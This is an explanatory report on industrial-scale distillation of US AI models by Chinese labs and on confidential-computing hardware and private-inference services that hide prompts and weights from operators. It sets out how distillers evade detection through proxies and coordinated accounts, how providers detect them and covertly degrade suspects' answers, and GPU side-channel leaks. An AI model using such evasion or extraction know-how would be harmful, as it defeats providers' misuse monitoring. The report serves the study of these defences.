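The proxies also put at risk the data of people and companies that have no part in distillation. Anthropic reports that proxy operators often save users' exchanges and sell them to laboratories for training. In one ten-day period, Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 requests from its own customers to Claude and presented the answers as its own model's. One of those customers, an engineer at a Chinese state-owned company, exposed internal code and working credentials this way. Other conversations that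 the laboratories fed to Claude came from routing services popular in the United States and Europe, and contained names, email addresses and company data.

### The accusation and the Chinese reply

On September 8, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew. Their paper, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), describes distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement" to it.

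The advisory includes no account records or measurements of how much any model improved, and some of its details are inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but those two models came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek could have used them for later versions of V3, but not for the R1 it released in January 2025. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI publishes for anyone to use. These errors make the advisory weaker evidence of what went into particular models, but they don't show that the accusation is false.

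China's government rejected the accusation the next day. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) quotes the foreign ministry calling on Washington to stop "unfounded accusations or smears". DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately comment. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the commerce ministry called distillation a neutral and common technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. It accused Washington of double standards and threatened countermeasures.

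The ministry is right that the technique is ordinary and that Americans benefit from Chinese work. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models. But the owners of those models published the weights for others to use, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI restrict using their models' answers to train competitors. The reply Xinhua reported also did not address the fake accounts and stolen keys, which are the stronger part of the American case.

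The law is less clear than either government suggests. Distillation itself is not illegal, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), so the American companies rely mainly on their terms of use. Paying with a stolen card is a crime whatever the buyer does with the model's answers. In talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments.

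### How much distillation explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a report by US House committees that likewise concludes that much of China's apparent progress rests on extracted capabilities. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, telling Reuters that distillation was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

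Copied text could account for a large share of a model's improvement in some skills, even if it is a small share of the training text. Developers first train a large model on trillions of tokens, and billions of copied tokens could not replace that stage. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, they would total about 300 billion. But later training, which teaches a model to reason and use tools, needs much less text. Reuters describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to train one of Alibaba's models further. Anthropic found in experiments that fewer exchanges than these laboratories collected could bring significant gains.

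The effects of tighter access should provide better evidence. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that distilled capabilities may not last as defences improve. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) carries a Reuters report that Z.AI has missed its November date for GLM-5.5, partly because of more effective safeguards against distillation. The report supports the American view, although it rests on one anonymous source. But in the same week Z.AI released GLM-5.4, and says that a new design lets the 750-billion-parameter model match models about three to four times larger. If the claim is true, it supports the view that engineering matters too.

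The effect of the safeguards will now be hard to isolate, because on November 19 the United States also restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. Moonshot expects that losing this computing power could double the time between its major releases, so a slowdown in 2027 could come from either the safeguards or the chip restrictions.

### Why a TEE does not help, and what providers do instead

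Someone can distill a model without reading the memory that a TEE protects, because the service must send every customer its answers in readable form. Attestation doesn't prevent this either, because it doesn't show the provider what a customer plans to do with the answers.

A TEE can make distillation harder to detect. A single request for a careful data analysis looks normal, so Anthropic recognises a campaign by seeing similar requests arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. A provider that cannot read prompts loses much of that evidence, though it can still see payment details, timing and volume. The same conflict between keeping prompts private and detecting misuse is behind the 30-day retention rule for Anthropic's most capable models.

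Providers now look for suspicious patterns, check new customers more carefully and share warning signs with each other and with cloud companies. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise them to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. These checks can also flag honest customers, such as a bank that moves a large archive of documents to a new account.

Anthropic has also restricted how developers reuse a model's earlier reasoning, which they often send back to the model so that it can continue a long task. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that, starting with Claude Fable 5.1, the API accepts this reasoning only if a permitted model produced it. For accounts created since August 31, 2026, the API also checks by default that nothing earlier in the conversation has changed. If either check fails, it drops the reasoning or rejects the request. Applications that edit or shorten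 old messages to save money have to adapt.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that its new methods have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. Anthropic calls this early evidence. It can count only the distillation it detects, so the estimate would be too high if some distillers had learned to disguise their activity as normal use. Z.AI's delay is some independent evidence that the defences work.

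The agencies' most aggressive recommendation is that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make them less useful for training. This avoids alerting the distillers, who would otherwise move to new accounts. However, a legitimate customer whom the provider suspects by mistake could also receive worse answers without knowing why. A bank that relies on a model for credit or compliance work has reason to ask its provider whether it alters answers this way and how a customer would find out.

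## How a confidential GPU server protects a model, and what it costs

Suppose the owner of a proprietary model wants to serve a bank from a cloud operator's data centre without letting the operator copy the weights. The server has Intel processors and eight NVIDIA GPUs, either H100s (Hopper generation) or B200s (the newer Blackwell generation). Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) let the processors run a confidential virtual machine. But the GPUs are separate devices, and on an ordinary server the host's administrators can read their memory directly. NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks this access and connects the GPUs to the virtual machine through encrypted channels.

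NVIDIA publishes little about how this mode works internally. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University reconstructed much of it by intercepting messages between NVIDIA's software and an H100. Their host had AMD processors, so their findings cover the GPU side of the server described here but not the Intel side.

### Starting the virtual machine and the GPU

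The operator switches the GPU to confidential mode. The setting takes effect only after a reset, which also wipes any data the previous customer left in the GPU's memory. The operator then starts the virtual machine, and the processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the host's software never has.

As the virtual machine starts, the hardware records measurements of the software the machine loads. A measurement is a hash, a short number computed from a file so that changing one character of the file gives a completely different number. According to *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026), the hardware measures the firmware (the lowest layer of software), and the firmware then measures the operating system. Measurement does not stop altered software from starting, but anyone who checks the measurements later can detect the change.

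The GPU is stricter because its several small internal processors run only firmware signed by NVIDIA. NVIDIA also burns a unique private key, the identity key, into each GPU during manufacture. The GPU uses the identity key to certify a second key, the attestation key. The GPU derives this second key from a secret in the chip and the measurements of its firmware, so different firmware would produce a different attestation key. A chain of five certificates connects the attestation key to NVIDIA's root certificate, so anyone who trusts NVIDIA can confirm that a signature came from a genuine GPU.

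NVIDIA's driver runs inside the virtual machine and agrees on a shared secret with the GPU through a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which lets two parties arrive at the same secret without revealing it to anyone who intercepts their messages. The driver and GPU derive all their encryption keys from this secret. An H100 uses 44 keys, with separate ones for commands, error reports and bulk data.

### Checking the evidence

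The model owner needs evidence from both the Intel processor and the GPU. A protected Intel program on the host signs the virtual machine's measurements with a key certified by Intel, producing a signed result called a quote. The GPU produces its own report with up to 64 measurements and signs it with its attestation key. The report includes a random number that the checker just sent, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.

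A program called a verifier checks this evidence. It can run inside the virtual machine or as a remote service, and NVIDIA offers both. For the GPU, the verifier confirms that the certificates are valid and that NVIDIA has not revoked them, then compares the measurements with the reference values NVIDIA publishes for each driver and firmware version. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the GPU can run programs only after this check succeeds.

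NVIDIA's reference values don't cover the rest of the virtual machine. Intel can certify that a quote is genuine, but only the model owner knows which operating system and serving software it approved. The owner must keep its own list of expected measurements and update it with every upgrade. It should also reject any GPU whose attestation report shows that NVIDIA's developer mode is on. That mode keeps the encryption on but re-enables performance counters that could reveal what a program is doing.

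### Releasing the key and loading the weights

Once the evidence passes, the owner can release the key to the encrypted weights. In EnclaveX, which Schambach and colleagues built, a key service does this for the owner. The service also runs in a TEE, so the owner checks its attestation before giving it a policy listing the acceptable measurements. When a virtual machine starts, it sends the service the processor and GPU reports. A module in the virtual machine's operating system then measures the program that will run the model, and the service releases the key only if that program also matches the policy.

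This extra measurement addresses a gap in ordinary deployments. Many clouds manage their machines with Kubernetes, a system for starting and supervising containers, and a Kubernetes administrator can open a command line with full rights inside a confidential virtual machine. If the key service checked only the virtual machine, it would send the key to a machine that the cloud's staff could enter. EnclaveX gives the key only to the approved program and disables the operating system's tools for copying memory. Two members of the team work for Scontain, which makes SCONE, the software EnclaveX is built on, so they have an interest in showing that the standard arrangement falls short, but the gap follows from how Kubernetes works.

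The virtual machine uses the key to decrypt the weights in its own memory. The GPU can't read that memory because TDX blocks access from every device. So the driver encrypts the weights again with a key it shares with the GPU and places them in a bounce buffer, which is ordinary memory that the host can also read. The GPU fetches them from there and decrypts them inside its own protected memory.

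This detour slows loading. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured about 10 gigabytes per second into a B200 in confidential mode and more than 50 without it. A one-terabyte model split evenly across eight GPUs puts 125 gigabytes on each, which would take about 12 seconds to load instead of about two. This delay hardly matters to a provider that loads a model once and runs it for days.

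NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* explains that attestation usually happens once, at start-up, so it adds no delay to individual requests. The evidence therefore describes the machine only as it was when it started. If an intruder exploits a bug in the serving software an hour later, the report that the key service has already accepted does not change.

### A request from the bank

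Before sending a client's file, the bank's software should verify the same evidence and then open an encrypted session that ends inside the virtual machine. If the operator's ordinary web server decrypted the traffic and passed it on, the operator could read every prompt, as a gateway can, even if the GPU had passed its checks. The evidence must also cover the key that the session uses. Otherwise a dishonest operator could show the bank a genuine report from one machine and receive its traffic on another.

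The virtual machine decrypts the prompt, splits it into tokens, encrypts them for the GPU and sends them through the bounce buffer. Each new token of the summary returns the same way. The virtual machine then encrypts the text for the bank.

When a model is too large for one GPU, the GPUs also exchange partial results for every token over NVIDIA's NVLink connections. These results are computed from the prompt, so they need protection too. Hopper GPUs send them unencrypted, so NVIDIA assigns all eight GPUs in the server to one virtual machine. This keeps other customers off the links, but someone with physical access could still try to tap them. Blackwell GPUs encrypt the links. NVIDIA says its next generation, Rubin, extends the protected area to a whole rack of 72 GPUs.

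### Encrypted memory and guarded memory

Data can be safe from the host because it is encrypted or because the hardware blocks access to it. The server uses both methods:

| Where the data is | H100 | B200 and B300 |
|---|---|---|
| The virtual machine's memory | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Bounce buffer | Contents encrypted, some labels readable | Same mechanism |
| Connection between processor and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted |
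| The GPU's own memory | Readable, behind a firewall | Probably the same |
| Links between GPUs | Unencrypted | Encrypted |

The GPU computes on unencrypted data, so an H100 holds the weights and the prompt unencrypted in its memory. A hardware firewall blocks the host from accessing that memory, and the only parts of the GPU that can copy data out for user programs encrypt it first. NVIDIA considers this protection sufficient because the memory chips are in the same sealed package as the processor, where common probing tools can't reach them.

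Sources disagree about whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their memory. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, say that the memory is encrypted, but they had no Blackwell GPU to test. Asad and Grunseid also describe the weights as encrypted in GPU memory, but their paper explicitly does not audit security. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, state that the memory stays unencrypted. Their statement is more credible because they work at Tinfoil, which runs its models on such GPUs and would gain from claiming more protection. One set of NVIDIA release notes mentions encrypted traffic to "external video memory" in one Blackwell mode, but that probably refers to cards whose memory chips sit outside the processor's package, unlike those of the B200 and B300.

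Gu, Valdez and colleagues tested how completely the firewall hides an H100 from its host by reading all 4.2 million addresses through which a host normally controls the GPU. In confidential mode, 99.78% of them returned zero, but 1,042 still returned a value. NVIDIA needs to leave some open so that operators can manage the hardware, and the researchers asked the company to explain what each one does.

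They also examined six routes between the processor and the GPU. The commands were encrypted, but the labels showing their order and status were not, and the duration of a large transfer gave a hint of its size. A hostile host could use these leaks to infer what kind of work the GPU was doing and, in some cases, to interfere with the order of commands. None of the findings exposed a prompt or any weights, and the team reported them to NVIDIA.

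The researchers were least able to check the route that carries prompts and weights, because NVIDIA's CUDA software is closed source. They saw CUDA request encryption keys, which suggests that it encrypts the data as intended, but they recorded the route's security as unknown.

### Who is shut out and who is still trusted

If everything works, the host system, the cloud's administrators and other customers cannot read the weights or the client's file. Customers don't share a GPU, because the supported modes assign each whole GPU to one virtual machine. Someone who attaches a probe to the server's main memory or the connection between processor and GPU sees encrypted data. The operator can still switch the machine off, and Nertney and Mandakolathur list sophisticated physical attacks as outside the design's scope.

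Both the bank and the model owner still have to trust Intel and NVIDIA, which designed the chips and certify the chips' keys. Anyone who controlled NVIDIA's signing key could approve firmware that leaks data. The companies' firmware must also be free of serious errors. Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in Intel's and AMD's confidential virtual machines, which the companies have had to fix with updates.

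Everything inside the virtual machine must also be trusted, including the operating system, NVIDIA's driver, CUDA and the serving framework. Anyone who can log in to the virtual machine must be trusted too. A bug in vLLM can expose a prompt just as it can on an ordinary server. GIFT-CC reduces this risk by keeping the framework outside the TEE.

NVIDIA also describes an arrangement for AI companies that rent a whole server and control all its software. The owner of the building and hardware is outside the trusted boundary, but the AI company's host software and administrators are inside it. This suits an AI company worried about the owner of the hardware it rents. It protects the bank less, because the AI company's staff control the machine that handles the bank's prompts.

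### Why a fixed cost shrinks as batches grow

GPU calculations run at almost full speed in confidential mode. The delays come from communication, including the many small commands the processor sends to start each calculation. Asad and Grunseid found that launching one calculation on a B200 took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode, an extra 12.25 microseconds regardless of the calculation's size.

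In each step, the server produces one token for every request in the batch. If a step normally takes T and needs n launches, then

share of throughput lost = (n × 12.25 µs) ÷ (T + n × 12.25 µs)

They found that vLLM needs about 185 launches per step. That adds 2.27 milliseconds to every step:

| Normal length of a step | Length in confidential mode | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 ms | 6.8 ms | 33.5% |
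| 15 ms | 17.3 ms | 13.1% |
| 30 ms | 32.3 ms | 7.0% |
| 60 ms | 62.3 ms | 3.6% |

The top row matches a real test with eight requests in the batch, in which vLLM's output fell from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. The other rows are illustrations. A larger batch makes each step longer because the GPU has more to compute, but the number of launches stays the same, so the fixed 2.27 milliseconds becomes a smaller share of the step.

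Software can also reduce n by using CUDA to record a sequence of calculations and replay it with a single command. In a synthetic test with 181 launches per step, confidential mode made each step take 2.41 times as long when the processor launched every calculation separately, and 1.04 times as long when it replayed one recording.

Batching does not remove every delay. After each step, the processor needs a copy of the token the GPU chose. Normally this copying happens in the background while the GPU starts the next step, but in confidential mode it blocks the program that schedules the work, so the GPU has to wait. With SGLang, another serving framework, this reduced a small model's throughput by 34% to 39% on one B200, and the loss did not shrink as the load rose from 16 to 64 simultaneous requests. Moving the copy to a separate thread restored almost all the speed. In a test of the adapted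 software with a larger model, the loss was less than 1% at ordinary request sizes.

Communication between GPUs adds overhead that such changes cannot remove. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10% to 18% less bandwidth between B200s, and the delay for small messages rose from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. They attribute this to encryption. Verma and Drean found nearly the same extra delay on Hopper GPUs, whose links are unencrypted, so most of the extra delay probably comes from setting up each exchange in confidential mode.

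### What the benchmarks found

The studies used different GPUs and software, and several of their authors have a commercial interest in the result:

| Study | Hardware | Cost of confidential mode | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100, AMD host | 4.4–7.5% of throughput | Support and hardware from Intel |
| Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) | One H100, Intel TDX | 10–18% of throughput | Employees of Anonym, part of Mozilla |
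| Schambach and colleagues | One H200, Intel TDX | 35–63% overhead | Two members at Scontain |
| Asad and Grunseid | Up to eight B200s, Intel TDX | 1–3% of throughput when adapted, 30–40% with stock software | Employees of Confidential.ai |
| Verma and Drean | Up to eight B300s or H200s, Intel TDX | Delay per token up 1% when adapted, 30% to over 100% with stock software | Tinfoil sells confidential inference |
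| NVIDIA | B300s, Intel TDX | 1.0–7.5% of throughput | Sells the GPUs |

Much of the spread in overhead comes from the serving software. Schambach and colleagues ran an early release of NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, and their overhead fell from 63% with one request at a time to 35% with 64. Verma and Drean tested a much later release that NVIDIA had adapted for confidential mode, and it was among the engines with the smallest overhead. A bank that asks a provider about the overhead of confidential mode should also ask which version of the serving software the figure comes from.

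Whether a company sells confidential computing does not predict its test results very well. NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance, but only two of the 14 settings it tested lost 2% or less of their throughput, and the average loss was 3.9%. That is still a good result, and NVIDIA published the slower settings in the same table as the faster ones. Tinfoil, which also sells the technology, published some of the least favorable figures.

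*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, by Wang and colleagues, tested Mistral-7B and the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B on a rented Google Cloud machine with confidential mode on and off. Confidential mode reduced total throughput by 15.0% for Mistral-7B and 17.5% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The paper reports these losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference by the confidential throughput instead of the normal throughput.

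Its figures for the wait before an answer starts, up 21.8% and 27.8%, are harder to interpret because the test overloaded the GPU. Requests for Mistral-7B arrived at 10 a second, while the reported speeds imply that the GPU could finish only about 1.5 a second. The queue kept growing, and the average wait reached 280 seconds without protection and 341 seconds with it. A bank would not run a service this way, so the percentages reflect the growing queue rather than how quickly a server responds when it can keep up with requests.

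Wang and colleagues also ran a more realistic test that kept a fixed number of requests in progress. With confidential mode off, Qwen3-30B-A3B's throughput peaked at 1.01 completed requests a second, with 40 requests in progress. With it on, throughput peaked at 0.84 a second, with 32 in progress. At 32 requests, the median wait for the first token was 20.8 seconds with confidential mode on and 2.9 seconds with it off. A provider that plans only for the average slowdown could run into long delays at busy times. The team suggests reserving 15% to 25% extra capacity for similar machines. It did not name its serving software. It had also turned off Secure Boot, which checks start-up software, so the test measures speed but not the security of a finished service.

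Chrapek and colleagues found a smaller loss on an H100 with a model about the size of Mistral-7B. The two studies used different processors and loads, and possibly different software, so their results don't establish which difference matters most.

### What the bank would pay for

The loss also depends on the task. On eight B200s, Asad and Grunseid's main test model, MiniMax-M2.7, lost about 1% of its throughput when it answered a 1,024-token prompt with 2,048 tokens, but 14.4% when it wrote only 256. The GPUs exchange most of their data while they read the prompt, so the slowdown at that stage takes up a larger share of the total time when the answer is short, as when the model summarises a long client file in one paragraph.

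The performance loss depends a lot on how the provider divides the model across GPUs. In one set of tests with 256-token answers, MiniMax-M2.7 ran with its attention calculations, which relate each token to the others, split across GPUs, and its loss grew from 9% with 4,000 tokens of input to 14.5% with 32,000. A different model, which kept each attention calculation on one GPU, lost 11% with 4,000 tokens and only 1.9% with 32,000. Using fewer GPUs can also help. In the main test, MiniMax-M2.7 lost 1.5% on four GPUs, compared with about 3% on eight, and still delivered 94% of the eight-GPU throughput.

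A provider has to buy more machines to make up for lost throughput. To do the work of 100 ordinary servers, it needs 100 ÷ (1 − loss) confidential ones. That is 103 servers at a loss of 3%, 118 at 15% and 154 at 35%. The choice of software can account for the difference between the lowest and highest of these figures.

Protecting the GPUs reduces performance more when a model is trained further on private data than when it is run. Asad and Grunseid measured losses of about 10% to 13% on eight GPUs, and Verma and Drean 18% to 32%. The largest losses in Verma and Drean's tests came from training that adjusts only a small set of added weights. Each step does less computing but needs almost as much coordination, so the fixed overhead is a larger share of the work.

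Confidential mode has drawbacks that throughput doesn't reflect. It disables the GPU's detailed performance measurements because they could leak information, which makes it harder for engineers to find out why a service is slow. It also blocks the fast direct connections between GPUs in different servers, which very large services often use.

Future hardware support should remove the need for the bounce buffer. Blackwell GPUs can in principle exchange encrypted data directly with a confidential virtual machine's memory if the processor, firmware and operating system all support it. Linux gained initial support for parts of this in February 2026, but the benchmarks above all used the bounce buffer.

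### Small models without a GPU

A bank that needs only a small model can run it on the processor alone, inside TDX or SGX. SGX is an older Intel technology that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested both with the Llama 2 models, using Intel's built-in matrix hardware. On one processor, TDX added 5.5% to 10.7% overhead compared with running directly on the machine, and an ordinary virtual machine would account for up to about half of that. SGX added 4.8% to 6.2% and requires trusting less software, but was harder to work with.

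Performance was much worse for models too large for one processor's memory. With the work spread over two processors, TDX added 12% to 24% overhead and SGX up to 230%, because neither places data well between them. The largest Llama 2 model was also slower than the target of 200 milliseconds per token, which is roughly the speed at which people read.

At Google Cloud's prices, generating text with a 7-billion-parameter model cost up to twice as much on a confidential H100 as on a processor with TDX when few requests arrived together, but the processor's cost advantage disappeared at about 128 requests. The processor also encrypts all its memory, which the H100 does not. Running a complete document search inside TDX, including its database, reduced the search's speed by 6% to 7%. A bank could therefore search its client files in a processor's TEE and send only the passages it finds to a GPU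 server.

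## Services in which the operator is meant to be unable to read prompts

On September 16, 2026, the Canadian company Cohere began selling a hosted service that is meant to prevent its staff from reading customers' prompts. Apple has run a similar system for its users since 2024, OpenAI began testing one in November 2026, and Anthropic has published a design. Almost everything known about these systems comes from companies that build or sell them.

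### What a Model Vault customer buys

Model Vault is a hosting product in which Cohere manages the machines and each vault serves only one customer. The new Encrypted version runs the model in a TEE that covers both the processor and the GPU. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, quotes a Cohere director saying that the Encrypted version costs no more than the standard one. Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* still calls it a beta with separate pricing, so buyers would need to confirm the price with Cohere.

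A bank must connect to an encrypted vault through a proxy, a small program from Cohere that the bank installs on its own machines. The proxy checks the vault's attestation and sends nothing if the check fails. If it passes, the proxy encrypts each request with a public key whose private key exists only inside the TEE. Cohere's *Calling an Encrypted Vault over the API* explains that the bank's applications can otherwise stay as they are. Cohere will run the proxy itself for demonstrations, but the customer then has to trust Cohere again, because the proxy handles unencrypted text.

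The choice of models is narrow. According to Cohere's *Supported Models*, each one runs on a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. The key-value cache uses some of that memory, so at one byte per weight a model must have fewer than 80 billion weights. Cohere's own models on the list are mostly for search, coding and transcription, so a bank that wants to summarise client files would probably pick an open-weight model from Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Alibaba or Mistral. Using one GPU also avoids the unencrypted traffic between GPUs in larger H100 servers. The service runs only in the United States so far, though Cohere plans to add the European Union and Canada.

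### What the proxy checks

The attestation covers the processor and the GPU together. According to Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, the evidence must show that the chips are genuine, debugging is off, confidential mode is on, and the software matches measurements Cohere has approved.

On AMD machines, the bank's proxy examines the evidence, with help from an NVIDIA service for the GPU. On Intel machines, an Intel service called Trust Authority examines it and issues a signed token, valid for a few minutes, which the proxy then checks. Cohere's *Compliance* notes that the AMD record is signed only with a temporary key inside the proxy, so nobody else can verify it later, whereas a third party can check Intel's signature. A bank that expects a regulator to ask about past requests therefore has a reason to prefer Intel.

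Kerner found it unclear whether the check happens once, when the machine starts, or on every request. Cohere now says that the proxy checks at the start of each session and whenever the encryption key changes, and that every response carries a certificate the bank's software can inspect. Repeated checks would expose a substituted machine, though probably not an intruder who exploited a bug in the approved software.

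The Model Vault app also shows a green shield beside each protected model. Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* warns customers not to rely on it, because nothing ties the display to the connection that carries their prompts. On Intel machines, out-of-date firmware produces only a warning, so the bank has to decide whether the firmware's known flaws matter.

### What Cohere and the cloud operator can still see

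The model's name has to be sent unencrypted so that the network can route the request. Cohere and the cloud operator can also see the size and timing of messages and the machine's response speed and load, and they can stop the machine. Cohere's *Security Model* lists among the remaining risks side channels in the chips, attacks by someone with deep physical access, and traffic patterns. Microsoft's researchers could often recognise a question's topic from message sizes and timing.

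Cohere tells customers that a court could not make it hand over their prompts, because it holds neither the text nor the keys. This should be true of past requests if ZDR works as described. But a government could try to force Cohere to change the software that handles future requests. The changed software would have different measurements, which Cohere would have to approve before any proxy accepted the vault. Cohere publishes its approvals as signed releases, and the signatures go into a public log, so a secret change would be difficult as long as someone reads the log.

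### The open-source promise

The bank can use an approved measurement to confirm that the vault runs the software Cohere chose, but somebody has to read the source code to learn what that software does with a prompt. At launch, Kerner reported that Cohere planned to publish the full serving stack so that outside auditors could confirm that it does not log or export data.

Cohere's current documentation suggests that much of this is done, but does not mark the September plan as complete. It describes the virtual machine's image, the container rules and the model-serving program as open source and reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles the published code should get files with the same fingerprints as those in the vault. The approved measurements are in a public repository called Integritee, and the proxy is also open source. A bank can check whether its own vault's software is reproducible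 by asking for the source of the exact version it runs, rebuilding it and comparing the fingerprints.

The chip makers and the cloud platform supply low-level firmware that will stay closed. Customers can identify it by its measurement but cannot inspect it. On Azure, for instance, Microsoft's firmware runs the virtual component that records what an AMD machine has loaded. Cohere lists the cloud provider among the parties that customers need not trust, which slightly overstates the protection its design offers, because the provider's administrators are shut out but some of the provider's code is part of the trusted computing base.

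### Apple, Anthropic and OpenAI

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple designs the chips, runs the servers and writes the software. An iPhone encrypts each request for particular servers and does not send it to any server whose software is missing from a public log. Apple publishes the software for researchers to examine. In October 2024 it also released a version they can run on a Mac and the source code of some components, and offered rewards of up to $1 million for serious flaws. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* reports that Meta followed in 2025 with a comparable system for WhatsApp.

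Users get this protection without doing anything, which is its great advantage. But Apple both runs the service and makes the chips that sign the evidence, so a user who distrusts Apple has no other company to rely on. Cohere's customers, by contrast, rely on signatures from Intel or AMD and from NVIDIA. *OpenPcc* (2026) is an attempt to build an open system of this kind on hardware anyone can buy, with separate roots of trust. Its prototype served a small Llama model on Intel TDX and an H100.

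Apple built Private Cloud Compute to protect users' data, and its own model weights were a lesser concern. That may change, because in January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Apple's next models would build on Gemini and that Apple's AI features would keep running on Apple devices and in Private Cloud Compute.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, written with the security firm Pattern Labs, describes the only one of these designs that gives equal attention to protecting the customer's data and the owner's model weights. It covers how encrypted weights reach the protected machine and how engineers build the software that runs there. The build process matters because an insider who changes the software before anyone approves its measurements can defeat the protections. The paper describes two ways to connect a TEE to an AI chip. Some chips, like NVIDIA's, have their own confidential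 mode. For others, a protected program on the processor passes data to the chip, so the chip and the connection need other protection. Both matter to Anthropic because it runs Claude on Google's and Amazon's chips as well as NVIDIA's.

The paper is a high-level design, and the Enterprise Frontier Safeguards that Anthropic has since offered protect only monitoring logs.

OpenAI has gone further with a proprietary frontier model. On November 25, 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that a small group of customers was testing Private Inference. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) describes attested hardware that keeps customers' prompts and answers hidden from OpenAI. 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026) reports that the product is in alpha, an early test stage, and has no price yet. It is one half of a package called Private Intelligence. The other half combines ZDR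 with Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's automated misuse checks, which are the subject of its white paper.

For now, only the test customers can check this. Others will be able to judge it once they can see which measurements OpenAI approves and whether outsiders may read the code.

| Service or design | State in early December 2026 | Who can check, and how | What it is meant to protect |
|---|---|---|---|
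| Cohere's Encrypted vault | On sale in the United States | The customer's proxy automatically, and anyone who rebuilds the published code | Prompts and answers |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | In use since 2024 | The user's device automatically, and researchers who study the published software | Users' data |
| Anthropic's paper | Published design | Through attestation, if Anthropic builds it | Customers' data and Anthropic's weights |
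| OpenAI's Private Inference | Test with a few customers | Test customers, through attestation | Prompts and answers |
| Proprietary model on the customer's machines | On sale from several vendors | The model owner before releasing the key, and the customer | The owner's weights, and the customer's data if the customer also checks |

A TEE that prevents the cloud operator from reading prompts should also prevent it from reading weights in the same memory. The last column shows differences in what each company promises.

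### Models installed at the customer's site

When a bank runs a proprietary model such as Google's Gemini in its own building, the TEE has to prevent the bank's administrators from accessing the weights. NVIDIA has published a blueprint for other model owners, and its *Trust & Threat Model* divides control between the model owner and the bank. The model owner decides which software may run but cannot access the bank's data stores or system logs. The bank decides which data may enter and what the system may log but never holds the unencrypted weights or their key. A third company supplies the software that runs the protected containers and produces the attestation evidence, so both sides have to trust it.

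As in a cloud deployment, a key service releases the decryption key for the model weights only after attestation. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes this as the moment when "the business agreement becomes enforceable".

*The On-Premises AI Dilemma* (Jaiswal, 2026) describes a commercial version from Fortanix, which sells the key service. The service withholds the key if anything differs from the approved state, with no manual override. This protects the model owner, but a routine firmware update could stop the model from starting and leave the bank without it until the vendor approves the new measurements. The bank should agree in advance who approves updates and how quickly.

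The vendor's software can still leak the bank's data, because the vendor approves the software, and approved software that sends usage reports to the vendor still passes attestation. Jaiswal also argues that the protection works equally well in both directions, which goes too far.

The bank's main protection is its control of the network, which lets it block every outgoing connection except those the key service needs. Fortanix's only customer example is an unnamed voice-AI company, so outsiders cannot check how well the arrangement works in practice.

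Physical attacks also matter more when a vendor's model runs on a server in the customer's own building. Cohere can treat them as a remaining risk because strangers rarely get into a cloud data centre, but a customer that wants to copy the model already has access to the server and can take as long as it likes.

### Watching for misuse without reading prompts

The main objection to all of these services is that a provider who cannot read prompts cannot see what customers do with the model. This is a small problem for Cohere, since most of the general-purpose models in its encrypted vaults are open-weight models that anyone can download and run without monitoring. It is a serious problem for the strongest proprietary models. Anthropic has a 30-day retention rule for those models because misuse can be spread over many sessions. The rule also has a commercial cost. Kerner relays reports that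 Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton restricted their use of Anthropic's models after Anthropic introduced it.

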